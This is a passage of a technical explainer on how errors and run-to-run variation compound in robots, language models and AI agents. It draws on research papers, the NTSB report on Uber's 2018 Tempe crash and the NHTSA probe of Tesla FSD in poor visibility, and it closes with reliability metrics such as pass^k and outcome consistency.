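It is also a worst-case result, which shows that such systems exist but not how common they are among real robots. Simchowitz and colleagues built and simulated one such system. Ordinary imitation drifted badly, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, drifted less. Random actions, and no action at all, caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned controller.

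If the system is unstable when left alone, as in the skid, the team no longer needs to assume a simple controller. They prove that no method that learns only from such recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Robots often use action chunking, in which a model predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the model gets a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth of errors if the system is stable when left alone.

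Chunking works because it interrupts the harmful feedback. Suppose the controller from the example above reacts wrongly only in the first action of each chunk of eight. Over one chunk, the error is multiplied by 1.1 once and by 0.9 seven times, which reduces it to 53 percent of its original size. If the controller reacted wrongly at all eight steps, the error would grow to 214 percent.

The proof uses a definition of stability that generalizes the recursion: the effect of any past disturbance must shrink by at least a fixed factor per step, apart from a constant multiplier. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller tracks whatever position the model outputs.

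Chunking is the wrong remedy for a system that is unstable when left alone. In the skid, eight steps without a correction would multiply the error by 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. For such systems, the team recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers from small errors. This works only if the expert can recover. In simulations of a running robot, adding enough noise helped about as much as more elaborate methods that collect the expert's corrections over several rounds.

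The two results are compatible because the remedies remove an assumption of the theorem. A chunked controller no longer bases each action on the current state, and noisy demonstrations cover more states.

### Text as a feedback loop

A language model also has feedback, because each token it chooses becomes part of its own input. Theoretical results on imitation are more favorable for text than for robots, because tokens are discrete. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and others that, with the loss function commonly used to train language models, longer sequences may not worsen imitation at all. However, such results concern average quality, and two equally good texts can still differ completely.

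To measure how fast two runs separate, researchers borrow the Lyapunov exponent from physics. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · exp(λt)

The number λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. In the recursion above, it is the natural logarithm of a, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and +0.095 for a = 1.1. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle and has a positive λ.

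Greater precision helps little in such a system. At λ = 0.3, a difference of one part in ten billion grows to full size in 77 steps, and a difference a thousand times smaller takes only 23 steps more. Weather forecasts have a limited range for the same reason, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. The paper distinguishes three kinds of step over which differences in a language model can grow: layers, training steps and generated tokens. Studies of "chaos in language models" often measure only one of these.

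### Jumps instead of steady growth

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in generated text. They slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, then generated text with greedy decoding and tracked how far the runs' internal states moved apart.

In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs at first chose the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states often shrank. Eventually one run chose a different token, and the distance jumped. An exponential curve generally fitted the measurements poorly, so the team also reports the number of tokens before the first difference.

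Jaca and colleagues consider this a sign of chaos, but the evidence seems to fit a token flipping at a near-tie better. A positive exponent means that even the smallest difference grows on average at every step, whereas here small differences tended to fade until one changed a token. Chu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with rounding errors, which stayed level until the first flip.

Within a single pass through the model, the effect of altering the input grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off, and then shrank in the last layers. The attention and feed-forward layers enlarged the effect, while the normalization steps, which rescale the numbers between those layers, counteracted that growth.

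### Three regimes in the arithmetic

The size of the disturbance also matters. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, shifted the input of two language models by amounts from about a tenth down to far below the rounding step, and compared the numbers just before the final scores. They distinguish three regimes:

- In the vanishing regime, the shift is so small that rounding removes it. The output stays identical to the last bit.
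- In the chaotic regime, the shift survives the first rounding and sets off a cascade of further rounding differences. The size of the response has little to do with the direction of the shift.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough to outweigh the rounding. The model responds strongly in some directions and weakly in others, as its weights would predict.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the first regime ended at shifts of around 10⁻¹⁰. Other number formats moved the boundaries but kept the overall pattern.

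The team reports amplification by factors above a million. The factor is the change in the output divided by the shift in the input, so it can be large even when the output barely changes. For example, if a shift of 10⁻¹¹ makes the output jump by 10⁻⁴, the factor is ten million. For most of the tiny steps the team tested, the output did not change at all.

Such jumps matter when two tokens are nearly tied. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the team adjusted the input until the top two scores were almost equal, then tested a fine grid of points around it. About 16 percent of neighbouring points had different top tokens. This confirms that the decision boundary is irregular at very small scales, but without this adjustment the prompt normally has a clear top token.

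All of this growth happens across the layers of one calculation, and none of the experiments follows it through a generated text. Islam and colleagues suggest that this growth explains why teams of AI agents failed on 23 to 31 percent of tasks in other studies. They did not test such teams, and the failures could have many other causes.

### Conditions that exclude chaos

The clearest case of true chaos comes from an unusual way of generating text. Software ordinarily feeds one chosen token back to the model, but some newer methods feed back a blend of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the input can vary continuously. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a simplified version in which the model receives a fixed prompt and one blended token, and each new blend replaces the previous one.

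Models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights either settled into a repeating loop of text or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a fixed push that Jones added to their internal state. Temperature alone produced chaos in eleven of fourteen models. In four long tests without the push, chaos occurred only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, a range that includes the common setting of 1.

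Jones also derives conditions under which this loop cannot be chaotic. Above a certain temperature, it always ends at the same point, wherever it starts. For the smallest model, this guarantee holds only above a temperature in the thousands, so it has little practical use.

At low temperatures, the margin between the two leading tokens matters. If Δ is the gap between their raw scores and T the temperature, the final step of the loop multiplies a small difference by an amount proportional to

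exp(−Δ/T) / T

At T = 0.1, this expression is 0.0005 for a gap of 1 and about 9 for a gap of 0.01. Chaos is therefore impossible at low enough temperatures if the gap always stays above some minimum, but possible if the loop keeps returning to near-ties. At a temperature of exactly zero, the loop feeds back single tokens, and because there are finitely many tokens, it must eventually repeat.

Jones then ran 384 loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the processor grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of the 192 repeating ones. When the shapes of the calculations stayed the same, the two runs were always identical. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the internal states of nearly all the loops diverged within a step or two, whether chaotic or not.

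### How much of this applies to ordinary use

Jones says that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system from the loop with one blended token. To see what carries over from the loop to ordinary generation, Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. Between the two runs, 21 percent of the answers changed with blended tokens, compared with 2.3 percent with ordinary greedy decoding.

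The difference was smaller for three reasoning models. Changing the batches altered 14 to 29 percent of their answers with blended tokens and 10 to 22 percent with ordinary random sampling. But nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached the length limit for its reasoning or answer. When both runs finished within the limits, none of 477 sampled answers changed. Divergence in the text thus seems to matter most when the model has difficulty with a problem or nears a length limit.

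Jones also ran a test to isolate the effect of feedback. On 128 addition problems with blended tokens, changing the batch altered 47 percent of a small model's answers. When Jones reset the stored numbers to those of a reference run before each step, so that no rounding difference could carry over, changing the batch altered 0.8 percent of the answers.

Chaos also did not make ordinary sampled answers less accurate. On multiplication problems, prompts with chaotic loops had a success rate 7.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

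### Longer reasoning and the share of variance

A measure that applies directly to ordinary use is how much a model's final answers vary over many attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues split the errors of several reasoning models into bias and variance. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. They then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence:

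error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

This share increased with reasoning length. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the trend, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had a clearly higher share of variance than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. The team found the same pattern on programming tasks for attempts with more actions.

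A larger reasoning allowance improved accuracy and slightly lowered the share of variance in all the models but one. The team suspects that models with more room to reason are better at correcting their earlier mistakes, which would mean a smaller *a* in the recursion.

Averaging several attempts lowers variance's share of the error much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 attempts per science question from the model o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, variance makes up 80 percent of the error. Averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to 0.01, or 20 percent of the remaining error. A robot that has already dropped a glass can't use this method, and the team acknowledges that it is impractical when actions can't be undone.

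*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, points out that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which doesn't depend on how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as fully coherent. The post also disputes the claim that larger models are often less coherent, since in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size.

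In replies to the post, members of the team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their summary overstated the implications. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised the summary but defended the paper. They described the results on model size as complex and the link with task length as extremely robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the explanation of that link. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the comparison within each question might reflect the questions and not a weakness of the models. Causation could also run the other way, because a model that wavers between answers will write more. The correlation between length and the share of variance is well supported, but the experiments don't establish that extra steps cause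 the variance.

### Success on longer tasks

If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all n steps succeed is 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of success | Chance that two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 23% |

The success rate keeps falling, while the variation between runs again peaks when half of them succeed.

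In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in four length groups, from tasks that take a person under five minutes to those that take over two hours. They planned three attempts per task with each of two ways of running the agent, and completed 23,392 attempts. With the standard method, average success was 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks and 59.8, 50.5 and 52.1 percent on the three longer groups, in order of length.

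The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of the task's length for an AI agent. On software tasks, a score that gives credit for partial work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document tasks, the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight actions from an agent.

The team also reports a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks divided by that on the two shorter groups. It was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest. Khanal and colleagues define the factor using variance across different tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task, although they present it as a measure of how much run-to-run variability grows on longer tasks.

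The factor adds little, as the last column below shows. It gives the ratio of the maximum possible variance, P(1 − P), for the longer tasks to that for the shorter ones, using only the published success rates.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Ratio of P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
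| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The two columns nearly match, but the factor doesn't show whether the variation is between tasks or between runs. The columns would match if it were all between tasks. They would also match if it were all between runs, because chance alone would then make the tasks' measured rates differ.

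Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability. This follows from the peak at 50 percent, because longer tasks move the best models towards 50 percent and the weakest models further below it.

Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. The paper cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at customer-service tasks, but succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task only 25 percent of the time. The second figure would also be 61 percent if nothing varied between runs, and 2 percent if every task had the same 61 percent chance of success. Some tasks were therefore reliable, while others varied from run to run.

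The paper also argues that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because a confused agent stays confused and its errors cluster. Success does fall faster for some of the weaker models. The team predicts the success rate on a long task by treating it as four independent short ones. Qwen3 30B's actual rate was 22.2 percent, below the predicted 33.0 percent, but DeepSeek V3's was 84.8 percent, above the predicted 74.5 percent.

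If every step has to succeed, clustered errors leave more runs without a failure than independent errors do. With two steps that each fail 10 percent of the time, 81 percent of runs have no failure if the errors are independent, and 90 percent have none if the errors always occur together. So clustering can't explain a success rate that falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. A faster decline suggests that the individual steps of longer tasks are harder, or that an agent becomes more likely to make its first mistake as the task goes on.

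In the second setup, an agent could save notes, which the software then fed back to it at every step. On the longer tasks, this lowered the partial-credit score of six models and made no clear difference for the other four. Khanal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the extra steps and the growing amount of text that the notes required.

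## What has this looked like in vehicles, clinics and military simulations?

Outside the laboratory, a model's wrong output usually passes through other software, and often through a person, before it does harm. Either can stop the error or make it worse. A fatal crash in Arizona is the best-documented case because investigators could reconstruct it almost to the tenth of a second.

### Tempe, 2018

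On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame. The report draws on the car's data, which showed no sensor failure.

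The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected Herzberg. Its software tracked her from then on but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the neighbouring lane |
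| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places it had been so far, and from a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted it would stay where it was.

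Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a few successive positions would have shown this. But each time the software gave her a new label, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. The labels came from perception software, which in such cars is normally a learned model. The rule for disregarding earlier positions was ordinary software that an engineer could have changed without retraining anything. Uber changed it after the crash, and the software now keeps the earlier positions when the label changes.

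### Why the changing label was not enough to kill

A steady label might not have saved Herzberg. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use some history, and the software still predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane. That history covered only a fraction of a second, so a longer one might have corrected the prediction. But part of the problem was that the software consistently failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

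Even so, the car had time to stop. Its software limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within these limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision. The software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision, when about 22 metres were left.

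The software then did nothing for another second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no signal that the pause had begun.

After the pause, another written rule had the car brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

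How much the pause mattered depends on the braking limits. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds but kept to those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. The police calculated that the car could brake much harder on that road, at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 of the remaining 22 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Real brakes take a moment to do so, but the impact would have been far slower.

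Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It was inactive whenever Uber's software drove the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, braking avoided the collision by giving her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

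### The operator

The operator was the last safeguard, and Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds.

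The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address complacency among the contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

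One factor in the crash was probably learned, at least four were ordinary design decisions (discarding the history, the pause, the rule against hard braking and the inactive Volvo brake), and one was human. Changing several of these could have prevented the death even if the label had kept switching. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That claim is based on a replay of one known accident, so it is less informative about how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

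It is also unclear why the label switched. Herzberg was moving and the car was getting closer, so the input changed constantly, and the published timeline does not include the scores behind each label. Sensor noise near a threshold or the changing view could have caused some of the switches. One crash also can't show how common such switching was. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the labels may have switched on many of those trips without consequence.

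### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating a different kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

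NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an alleged defect in how FSD responds to poor visibility. It reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA counts nine such crashes, one of them fatal. It also found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

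The chain therefore begins with light or dust in front of a camera, which leads the perception model to miss a vehicle. The software that monitors visibility should catch this, but it also appears to be learned. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of this monitor, and for the thresholds at which they trigger. The alert is ordinary software, and the driver is the last link.

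A Tesla's monitor has to judge visibility from the same cameras that the glare has impaired, so glare can disable both the perception and the warning. A driver who sees no alert may reasonably assume that the system can see. The Tempe car did not have this weakness, because Herzberg's movements were visible to its radar and lidar as well as its cameras.

A monitor that triggers too easily may slow the car or alert the driver when nothing is wrong. The regulator has asked Tesla which changes since April 2023 were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the monitor miss more real cases.

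### Where the investigation stands

The regulator upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, according to NHTSA (2026). The upgrade means that investigators decided the case deserves closer examination, not that they found a defect. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains that if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one.

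The July letter contained 24 questions, with all answers originally due on 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight, including those on the individual crashes, its driver alerts and false braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. As of that memo, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor announced a finding.

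Little of Tesla's side is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the regulator to keep marked parts of its first answers confidential indefinitely, arguing that competitors could use them and hostile readers could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the case was upgraded, according to Newsday.

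Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to the regulator, Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also announced a method called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 the regulator still did not know which cars had it.

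The nine crashes are weak evidence about how often FSD fails in poor visibility. Investigators selected them because visibility was poor, and there is no count of the foggy or dusty trips that ended safely. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify them all. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the monthly distance driven with FSD, which would allow an overall crash rate but not a separate one for fog or glare. None of this shows whether the same car would respond differently to the same scene twice. The allegation is that poor visibility makes a failure more likely, and such a failure could be perfectly repeatable.

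### Altered messages from patients

In a clinic, the chain can start with a patient's message describing symptoms and end with a decision about care. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how much details without medical meaning affect a language model's recommendations. They added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic wording to patient messages without changing the symptoms. They then asked several models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have further tests.

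The altered messages led the models to recommend that patients manage their condition at home about 7 to 9 percent more often. This shift is in one direction, so it does not average out over many patients. People who type badly or sound unsure of themselves would systematically receive less care.

As with average accuracy, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a net shift, so more individual recommendations may have changed than these percentages show. To separate the effect of the typing errors from ordinary run-to-run variation, a tester would also have to send the unaltered messages several times and count the changes between those runs.

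The experiment tests only the learned model and measures changes in its advice. The number of patients harmed would depend on later steps. In a hospital, ordinary software would pass on the message, and a nurse or doctor might read both it and the model's recommendation. A clinician who reads the original message can notice that a patient with chest pain should not stay at home, but is less likely to notice from the model's summary alone.

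### Language models in simulated crises

In military crisis simulations, or wargames, players respond to an unfolding confrontation between states. Researchers have used language models as players, partly because armed forces have been testing such models as advisers. In early experiments, the models chose from a fixed list of actions, which makes answers easy to count but hides differences between plans that fall under the same listed action.

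In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave each of five models the same scenario repeatedly and collected free-form text answers. They compared the answers with a score that matches words by meaning, so a paraphrase of the same plan counts as similar. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some of the recommended plans had little or nothing in common. Hiding the names of the countries or changing the sampling temperature did not remove the inconsistency.

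They also set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could produce more inconsistency than random sampling had. A staff officer who turned off sampling to get consistent advice could therefore still get a different plan after rephrasing the question. The score measures only how much two plans differ, not which is more dangerous. The models are also several generations old.

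In the more recent *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is evidence that pressure described in a prompt can change what a model decides, but not that it makes the model less consistent, because a model that escalates in every game with a deadline is quite predictable. The deadline also existed only in the scenario and did not reduce the model's computing time.

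Both experiments found that models are inconsistent in crises, but they don't establish that crises cause the inconsistency, because neither compares repeated answers in a crisis with repeated answers to a routine peacetime decision. That comparison would need the same models, equally long prompts and equally open questions, since a question with many defensible answers will produce more varied answers even without a crisis.

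A simulation can show that a given model, with a given prompt, gives conflicting advice on the same facts, but not what a government would do with that advice. The model receives the scenario as a finished text, while a real command receives late and contradictory reports. In these experiments, the software also enters the model's choice directly into the game or the researchers' data, without staff to question it or a commander to reject it. The experiments don't show whether real commanders would filter out an erratic recommendation or follow the first one they see because they never learn that a second run would have produced another.

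### How a late handover enlarges an error

The two road cases document what can happen when software leaves a problem to a person at the last moment. In Tempe, the arithmetic is short. The software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, took 4.4 seconds to recognize that it was on a collision course, and then paused for one second:

5.6 − 4.4 − 1.0 = 0.2 seconds

At 5.6 seconds, the system had mislabelled an object more than 100 metres away, and light braking would have been enough to compensate for the error. By the time the alarm sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and no driver could have stopped it. The labelling error was no worse than before, but the delay had left almost no time to compensate for it.

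The same trip gives a rough measure of how much time the operator would have needed. About 19 minutes earlier, the system alerted her that it was about to hand back control, and she took it 3 seconds later. That was probably less urgent, so she might have reacted faster in an emergency. But a car at 72 km/h covers 60 metres in 3 seconds, and the final alarm gave her only 0.2 seconds. Volvo's simulated warning would have given her 2.5 seconds, close to the time she needed.

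Uber's design also gave the operator the hardest part of the task. The software handled routine driving but handed over emergencies that exceeded its braking limits, without alerting her when the one-second pause began. She was expected to notice the danger unaided after half an hour with little to do.

In its July letter, NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine Tesla crashes indicate that drivers may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asks for four intervals: from the first appearance of the fog or glare to its detection, from detection to the decision whether to disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the handover of control. A long delay in any of these leaves the driver less time to take over, as the 4.4 seconds did in Tempe.

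The regulator is also looking at how noticeable the alert is. In its letter, it asks why a 2024 update removed the chime from the warning that FSD is degraded and changed the warning's colour from red to yellow. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away will miss the warning. The regulator also lists public statements that could affect whether drivers watch the road. In one, Tesla's account on X claims that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replies "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a driver who asks whether it is possible to text while FSD is driving. A driver who believes these statements will be slower to take over in fog, where the regulator suspects the alert comes too late.

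## How can the variation be tested, and what do regulators ask to see?

The Tempe investigators had a single run to reconstruct, but a tester can run the same scene hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. The tester first needs to measure how much the system varies when nothing changes, because otherwise they can't tell what effect a change had.

### A test procedure

The tester first fixes as much as possible: the weights, software version, processors, number format, batch size and random seed. The system then processes the same recorded input, identical to the last bit, many times. If the outputs all match, any difference in later tests must come from something the tester changed. If they differ, the system has a source of variation that the tester has not yet controlled. The tester can then measure how much each known source contributes by letting one vary at a time, for instance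 by switching random sampling back on or adding other requests to the batch.

Such a baseline prevents false conclusions. When Cui and colleagues moved a camera that one of their robot models did not use, 1.5 percent of its outcomes changed anyway. If the model had used the camera, they could easily have blamed the movement for those changes.

The more times a tester repeats a run, the rarer the flips they can find. If a flip occurs in 1 percent of runs, a tester has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it in five repeats. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 299 repeats.

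Next, the tester takes a single condition, such as noise in the camera image, and makes it worse in stages while keeping everything else fixed. This shows at what level the system starts to fail, and whether it fails gradually or all at once. LIBERO-RIG, the benchmark with eleven robot faults at five levels, is a good model for this test. A tester should also repeat each attempt, to separate an increase in failures from an increase in variation.

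The next step is to test faults in combination to see whether they reinforce each other. Eleven faults at five levels make 55 single tests, but 1,375 tests of two faults at a time. Few teams could run all of those, so it makes sense to choose faults with a common cause, such as the effects of fog on a camera and a lidar.

Recordings are often enough to test a perception model, but they don't react to what the system does. The final tests therefore run the complete system in a simulator or on a test track, with its controller, its fallback software and any human operator. These tests can show whether a warning leaves enough time to act and, if the runs are long enough, whether errors grow or fade. In Tempe, testing only the labels would have revealed that they kept switching, but not the one-second pause before braking.

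### Flip rate, pass^k and outcome consistency

The flip rate is the share of runs whose output differs from a reference, usually the most common output for that input. A single run is a poor reference because it may have produced an uncommon output. If a model answers "pedestrian" in 90 percent of runs and "cyclist" in 10 percent, the flip rate is 10 percent measured against the most common answer, but 90 percent measured against a run that answered "cyclist". For text, the tester also has to decide whether any changed word counts as a flip or only a changed answer.

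The flip rate takes no account of whether an output is right. For that, testers use pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It is the strict counterpart of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 33 percent, while pass@4 is 100 percent.

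Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a further measure, outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the task always ends the same way and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two runs end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). The score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 minus twice that probability.

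With few runs, this measure tends to be too high. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but after five runs it scores 0.20 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to zero by chance.

### What an average success rate hides

All three systems in this table succeed in 90 percent of single attempts.

| System | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
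|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, and solves the rest half the time | 80% | 0.80 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 1.00 |

If a system always fails the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and avoid using the system for them. But if it fails one time in ten on every task, no task is safe to delegate without a check.

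Both measures need to be read alongside the ordinary success rate, because an agent that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency, and a low pass^k may mean either that a system varies a lot or that it fails a lot.

### Fifteen models working as agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

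Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then introduced one kind of change at a time. They rephrased the instructions in five ways that imitated real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. They made tools fail with timeouts and server errors. They changed data formats, for example turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM or renaming a database field. For each kind of change, they divided the accuracy with the change by the accuracy without it, and capped the result at 1.

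Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. That score averages consistency, robustness and how well the agents predicted their own success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team suggests this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but carry them out in a different order.

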